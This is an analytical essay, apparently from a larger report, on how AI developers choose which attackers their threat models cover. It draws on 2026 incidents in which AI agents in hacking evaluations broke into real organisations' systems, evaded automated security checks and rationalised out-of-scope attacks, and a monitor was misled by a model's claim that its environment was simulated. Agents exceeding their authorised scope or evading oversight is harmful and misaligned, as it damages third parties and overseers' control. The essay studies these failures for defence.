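The incident largely fits METR's conclusion from the spring. The agents lost access to Hugging Face once its staff acted, and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what they were doing. But their poor stealth protected OpenAI less than METR's findings might suggest. Their activity was conspicuous enough to bring down an internal service, yet 11 days still passed between their reaching the internet again and the alert that led to their discovery.

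Stopping individual agents also did not undo everything they had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. An attack can therefore continue after the agents that began it have stopped, even if none of them tries to survive.

### An open connection at Anthropic

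OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had by then reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

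Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used a password from one of those systems to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

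In July, Anthropic regarded the models' attacks on real systems as closer to an operational failure than a fault in their aims. It argued that the models attacked because they mistook the systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped.

Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

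Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but largely continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence but not the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was doing. Anthropic also found that the model was reckless, meaning that it was willing to risk harm to complete the task.

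Of the other two models, the research model did not stop in most reruns, so its good behaviour in July may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because it could reach the company from the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

These differences affect which safeguard would help. Clearer instructions might well have stopped Opus 4.7 but would have been less reliable with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led one of the monitors Anthropic tested afterwards to wrongly conclude that no real harm was taking place. Other safeguards, including the filters on Anthropic's released models, would have blocked the attack.

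Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often a model would attack a real system, because it depends on how many tests happened to combine an open connection with a target the model could not reach or a task it could not finish. The OpenAI incident shows that the rate can rise quickly when many tasks are impossible and the agents can talk to each other.

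### Two pauses at OpenAI

In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and was introducing new monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they have to pause the training or test.

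This would probably have made a difference in June, because the alert on 27 June was real. An hour is also short compared with the nearly 13 hours that the agents in the Hugging Face attack took to get from running commands on one worker to controlling much larger parts of the system. The rule still depends on the tools detecting the activity and on staff not dismissing a real alert.

Despite the changes, there was another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training now runs without any live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

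OpenAI designed the later measures for a more capable attacker than it had assumed in July. It now plans for the possibility that agents will compromise any single service or machine, including through an unknown flaw, and it no longer relies on one shared service to keep them off the internet. But a system that can stop a model in 35 seconds helps only after someone has decided to stop it, and in the summer that decision took weeks.

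### Whether "attacker" is the right word

The word "attacker" usually implies an intent to do harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of its four incidents, and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did try to evade automated security checks, but they very rarely mentioned hiding from humans in their written reasoning. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it consulted the other agents first. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person.

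That veto is hard to square with a simple picture of a hostile attacker. But the agents are also hard to call innocent, since many of them wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, much as people who cheat at work do, that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

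Hugging Face's staff had to find the intruder, shut it out and replace stolen passwords, whatever its motive. In a threat model, "attacker" can reasonably mean anything whose actions the safeguards have to stop, whether or not it has bad intentions, or any intentions at all.

The model's motive matters more when a developer chooses a fix. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its released coding product. Removing impossible tasks should help too. Neither measure would do much against a model that was determined to cause harm and waiting for an opportunity. Developers may overlook easy fixes if they assume every incident is sabotage, or rely on fixes that wouldn't stop a hostile model if they assume every incident is a misunderstanding.

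### What a threat model based on intent misses

Someone looking for sabotage will naturally start where a hostile model could gain most, such as the servers that hold its weights or the code that monitors it. The first warning at OpenAI came from an agent that was trying to fill in a spreadsheet and could not open the files it needed. That task would hardly have appeared on a list of opportunities for sabotage.

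The attack also came at an unexpected time, during a test. OpenAI's filters and other protections were off for the test, and a test of hacking ability looks safe if the only danger is that someone might misuse the result. A proposed US law also treats testing differently. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example. The bill would require developers to report certain serious events, including loss of control, but only if they happened outside red teaming or other structured testing. An attack like this one could therefore be exempt. The exemption was not a response to the attack, because the draft dates from before either company had disclosed it.

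Monitors designed to detect plotting can miss this kind of behaviour too. While Wijk and colleagues were at OpenAI, researchers there were searching the records for severe deception and had not yet found anything notable. The agents had openly discussed breaking into another company. A monitor that checked whether an agent was using systems outside its task would have had much more to find.

An estimate based on intent can also be far too low. Hostile models may be extremely rare, but impossible tasks aren't. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be attacked in the required way. A developer that had put the chance of a hostile agent at one in a million would have expected practically no attacks from the 1,200 agents on the message board, but 700 joined in. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never reached that point, but even across all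 of them, 700 is far more than the developer would have expected.

The evidence on motive in METR's report included agents that overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, as agents did in July. But the report's conclusion was about whether agents could set up a lasting operation inside an AI company. A brief attack on a different company, by agents pursuing a better score, could do serious damage without being such an operation. OpenAI had a similar warning. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it reported that a model designed to work for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

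Defenders of control evaluations can reply that assuming hostility covers these cases, because safeguards that would stop a model that wanted to escape should also stop one that escaped while looking for answers. This holds if the stand-in is as capable as the real model, can work with as many copies for as long, and tries the same routes, and if the safeguards are running when the real model acts. At OpenAI, several safeguards were not running. A stand-in that testers have told to steal the model's weights might also ignore the shared software service unless it was on the way to them.

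A test that uses a model told to attack therefore needs a companion test in which the model gets no such instruction. Testers could give many copies of a model several days to work on a task that can be completed only by a forbidden route, and count how many take it. Anthropic has added a small version of this to its pre-release tests, using a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In a recreation of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

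## Ways to test the choice of attacker

Giving a model an unsolvable task can show that a company was wrong to plan only for deliberate sabotage. Threat models leave out many other attackers, and companies often discover that they should have included one only when that attacker succeeds. Testers can look for these mistakes earlier by varying the attacker's means or choosing the attacker themselves. Companies can also record which attackers they excluded and why, revise the list after incidents, and let outsiders dispute it. Some evidence supports each of these practices, but little of it shows that they uncover more mistaken exclusions than ordinary testing does.

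### Reporting where the defence fails

Many tests assume one type of attacker and report a pass or a fail. Testers can instead give the attacker more money, time, skill or knowledge until the defence fails, and report how much it took. This is a sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes.

For the paper file in the office safe, a sensitivity analysis would show that a novice needs $20,000 but an expert needs only $7,000. The company assumed a novice with $10,000, so it would then know that its verdict holds only if the attacker is not an expert and does not hire one.

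Changing one quality at a time can miss combinations that let an attacker succeed. Suppose a novice with $5,000 fails to get the file. A novice with $10,000 also fails, as does an expert with $5,000, but an expert with $10,000 succeeds. With six qualities at three levels each, changing one at a time tests only 13 of the 729 possible attackers.

Testing even 13 attackers can leave little evidence about each one. If testers divide 300 failed attempts evenly among them, each makes about 23, and the upper limit on each attacker's success rate is about 12 percent, compared with about 1 percent for a single attacker who made all 300. Testers can vary the time allowed more easily, because recording when each attack succeeded also shows what a shorter test would have found. Knowledge is harder to vary, because testers can't forget how a filter works once they have read its description.

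Experiments have shown that changing the attacker can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. For example, when US and British government testers designed new attacks for a 2024 Claude model, the attack success rate rose from 11 to 81 percent. This is good evidence that assuming a single attacker can mislead evaluators, but it doesn't show that companies choose better attackers after seeing where a defence fails. Varying the attacker also tests only the qualities and paths that the analyst has listed, so it would miss any that the analyst overlooked.

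### Letting testers choose the attacker

To find attack paths it may have overlooked, a company can tell testers what it needs to protect and let them decide who would attack it and how. For example, testers told only to obtain a protected file by any safe and legal route might look for a copy in the recycling bin on the first evening. The testers would then describe the attacker they had played so the company could check whether its threat model included anyone similar. Public red-team competitions offer only some of this freedom because the organisers usually choose the goal and the point of entry.

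Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge assumptions and that AI developers have narrowed it to finding flaws in finished models. They want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the project needs AI and how an adversary might exploit it. They also report that most AI experts fail to consider insiders.

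*From Firewalls to Frontiers* notes that none of the 99 papers it discusses on AI red teams reported a preparatory stage. Security testers can use that stage to work out which parts of a system are valuable and likely to attract attackers. The teams may have prepared without reporting it. Both papers argue from older military and security practice, which is not evidence that teams with more freedom find more bad exclusions.

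### Millennium Challenge 2002

An American war game shows what a red team can find when it has this freedom, and why organisers may take it away. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the largest joint experiment the country had conducted, with more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 locations. The experiment combined live forces with computer simulations to assess Rapid Decisive Operations, a concept for fighting future wars.

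The blue side represented the American forces of 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, playing a rogue general in a Gulf country. General Buck Kernan, who oversaw the game, had publicly promised "free play" in which Van Riper could win.

Van Riper (2002) explains in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that he expected Blue to attack no matter what he did, so he struck first. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields signalled to aircraft with lights. The day before the attack, about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and he saw no reaction from Blue.

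Red then attacked with missiles from commercial ships and with aircraft that kept radio silence. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the attack destroyed 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. The organisers paused the game, "refloated" most of the fleet and restarted. They counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they based the losses on what would let Blue continue.

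The organisers also restricted what Red could do. Only Blue could start fights at night. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Red's chief of staff, and Van Riper then stepped down as commander. The organisers refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons. They told Red which air defences to switch on so that Blue could destroy them, and scripted the surrender of two islands because Blue lacked the forces to take all four. When Blue could not find the red general, the organisers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him.

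In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a transcript of a Department of Defense press briefing, Kernan defended these decisions. He said the game was an experiment to test concepts, and that Van Riper had judged it as an exercise between two forces. Real troops were taking part, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a war, Blue would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed elsewhere, but in the game it could do neither. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

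He also argued that the simulation had made the fleet too easy to sink. The live ships had to stay in permitted training areas near the shore, and the simulation placed their virtual counterparts there too. In a real war, the fleet would have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic.

Van Riper's report partly answers this. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged the damage to each ship. After the organisers found that Blue's simulated missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles, he removed all the hits by air-launched missiles, and the fleet's losses fell by only one ship. But this correction did not allow for the ships' position near the shore, so the attack is weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

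Kernan's reasons justify the restart, since thousands of troops would otherwise have lost their training. But Blue's later victory isn't evidence that its concepts would defeat an enemy free to adapt. Van Riper concluded that the organisers had scripted the game towards a quick Blue victory and that it was useful only as training. The second conclusion goes slightly too far, because a game with a scripted enemy can still test whether a headquarters plans quickly and shares information. Kernan said he was taking forward only two of the four main concepts, both of which concerned how to organise staff.

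The organisers could have kept both results by reporting the first defeat, the faults in the simulation and every later restriction together. Instead, Jones reports, the official account described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", and Van Riper's report stayed secret for more than 20 years. Kernan preferred to test such concepts in simulation, where organisers can stop, reset and try again. A red team could act freely in simulation first, when no troops have to wait for the result.

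### A record for each exclusion

The war game also showed that information about an attacker helps little if nobody acts on it. A military assessment written before the game had noted signs that Red was practising simultaneous missile strikes on an important American ship or group of ships. Blue's database also described Red's unusual communications. Yet staff in the control group assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's main network, Red would switch to phones that Blue could intercept.

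A company can reduce this risk by recording each attacker it excludes, along with the reason, who is responsible for the decision, and the conditions for reconsidering it. The entries below are for an invented AI company.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Excluded attacker | An engineer with lasting access to the model's weights who steals a copy, alone or for money |
| Reason based on the threat | Only 40 people have this access. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a year, the chance of a theft is about 0.4 percent a year |
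| Reason based on cost | Requiring a colleague to approve every command would slow research by about 10 percent |
| Weakest assumption | The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess |
| Safeguards that still apply | Access logs, and a limit on how fast data can leave the system |
| Owner | The head of security |
| Objection | One engineer thinks a patient colleague could get around the data limit |
| Reopen the decision if | More than 100 people have access, a new model can do an AI researcher's work, another AI company reports a theft by staff, or a test shows that the data limit fails |
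| Next review | 1 June 2027, even if none of these things has happened |

The threat and the cost have separate entries so that a reader can tell which one was the reason for the decision. Government auditors could not easily tell this for the list of weapons for nuclear plants. The number of people also matters, although Anthropic did not publish it when it excluded similar insiders in 2025. In the example, the company reconsiders when the number reaches 100 because the estimated chance of theft would then be about 1 percent a year.

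Conditions for reopening the choice of attacker have to be specific enough for someone to notice when they occur. A count of people with access is more specific than "if the threat changes", which leaves the owner to decide whether it has. For the DES cipher, a condition such as "reopen if anyone publishes a design for a machine that can break DES and costs $1 million or less" would have given the US government a clear reason to act on Wiener's design.

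That is an argument from hindsight, and there is no good evidence that companies that keep such records find more bad exclusions. A record can also become a formality, especially if one owner has hundreds to review. But keeping one takes only a few hours, and researchers would need these records to measure how often exclusions fail.

### Updating after incidents

One condition in the example is an incident at another company. Such incidents matter because a single company will rarely see enough of its own to learn from.

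Suppose a company thinks insiders steal weights about once in every 100 company-years, and gives that belief the same weight as having observed one theft in 100 company-years. If it has no thefts over the next year, its estimate falls only from 1 percent to 1/101, or 0.99 percent. If 50 similar companies instead share their records and report a total of two thefts that year, the estimate becomes (1 + 2) / (100 + 50), or 2 percent, which is double the original estimate even though the company itself had no thefts.

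Some of the best evidence for this practice comes from Anthropic, which searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found similar break-ins. By contrast, airline regulators did not plan fully for a threat inside the cockpit after three earlier crashes. Anthropic may have responded differently because it could answer a specific question from its records, while the regulators would have had to redesign a system they thought protected passengers from hijackers.

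Incident data also omit attacks that nobody noticed or reported. A company that relies on such data will prepare for a new kind of attack only after the first one has happened. It may also overreact to the latest case and neglect attackers who have not been in the news.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The people who wrote a threat model may struggle to see what it is missing, or may not want to add an attacker they lack the resources to stop. Outsiders can help if they can see enough of the company's work and are free to publish what they find. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside organisations, called embedded assessors or evaluators, access from within the company.

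On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

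OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
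| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Publication | No company veto, but some redactions | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on the work | Control over its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |
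| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |

METR has the most freedom to question the choice of attacker, because it publishes its own risk assessments. In its spring study of four AI companies, METR chose which threat to examine: a group of agents operating without permission. It could likewise examine an attacker that Anthropic had left out. But the right to publish an objection does not oblige the company to test it.

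The published scopes of Apollo Research's and Transluce's work with OpenAI largely determine who the attacker is. Both study the model's own behaviour, so a dishonest engineer or a criminal group falls outside their work. Transluce will review both the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, so it may find that they miss some kind of misbehaviour by a model. But the terms Transluce lists do not let it change OpenAI's threat model. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

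OpenAI had set much of this direction in advance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems before publication. Agreeing on a subject makes a short study manageable, but it also lets the company being assessed help decide which threats the assessors look for.

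OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Such access could help assessors find excluded attackers, because an engineer may know about a weakness that no official document mentions. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

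Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. This is a persuasive case for testing earlier, but it doesn't show that access is enough. OpenAI's own employees had more access than any outsider, and in June they still let the test continue. Outsiders may be more willing to question such a decision, but they can do so only if they hear about it in time.

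Outsiders can find things a company has missed. METR found several new vulnerabilities during a three-week red-team exercise at Anthropic, but they were in defences against an attacker Anthropic had already considered. The embedded programmes are too new to show whether outsiders are also better at noticing an attacker the company has left out.

### What a stronger attacker costs

Companies could try to avoid bad exclusions by assuming a stronger attacker, but this makes tests more expensive. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, hiring two experts to attack a filter for 20 hours each would cost $8,000, and hiring them for 400 hours each would cost $160,000. Outside assessment is also expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build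 capacity for independent evaluation.

A very strong attacker may also defeat every defence, which would hide the differences between them. Suppose one filter withstands attack for 10 hours and another for 60. Both would fail a 400-hour test scored only as pass or fail, although the second might stop most attackers. Reporting when each filter failed would show the difference without any extra testing.

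Preparing for a rare attacker can also take money from defences against common ones. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance each year of losing $1 million to a break-in with a stolen password, and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $50 million to an insider who steals its model. The expected losses are $100,000 and $50,000 a year. If $20,000 would halve the first risk and $200,000 would halve the second, the company should deal with passwords first.

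But if the stolen model could cause $1 billion of harm to other people, the expected loss from the insider rises to $1 million a year, and halving it would save $500,000 a year, well above the $200,000 it costs. A company that counts only its own losses would still exclude the insider.
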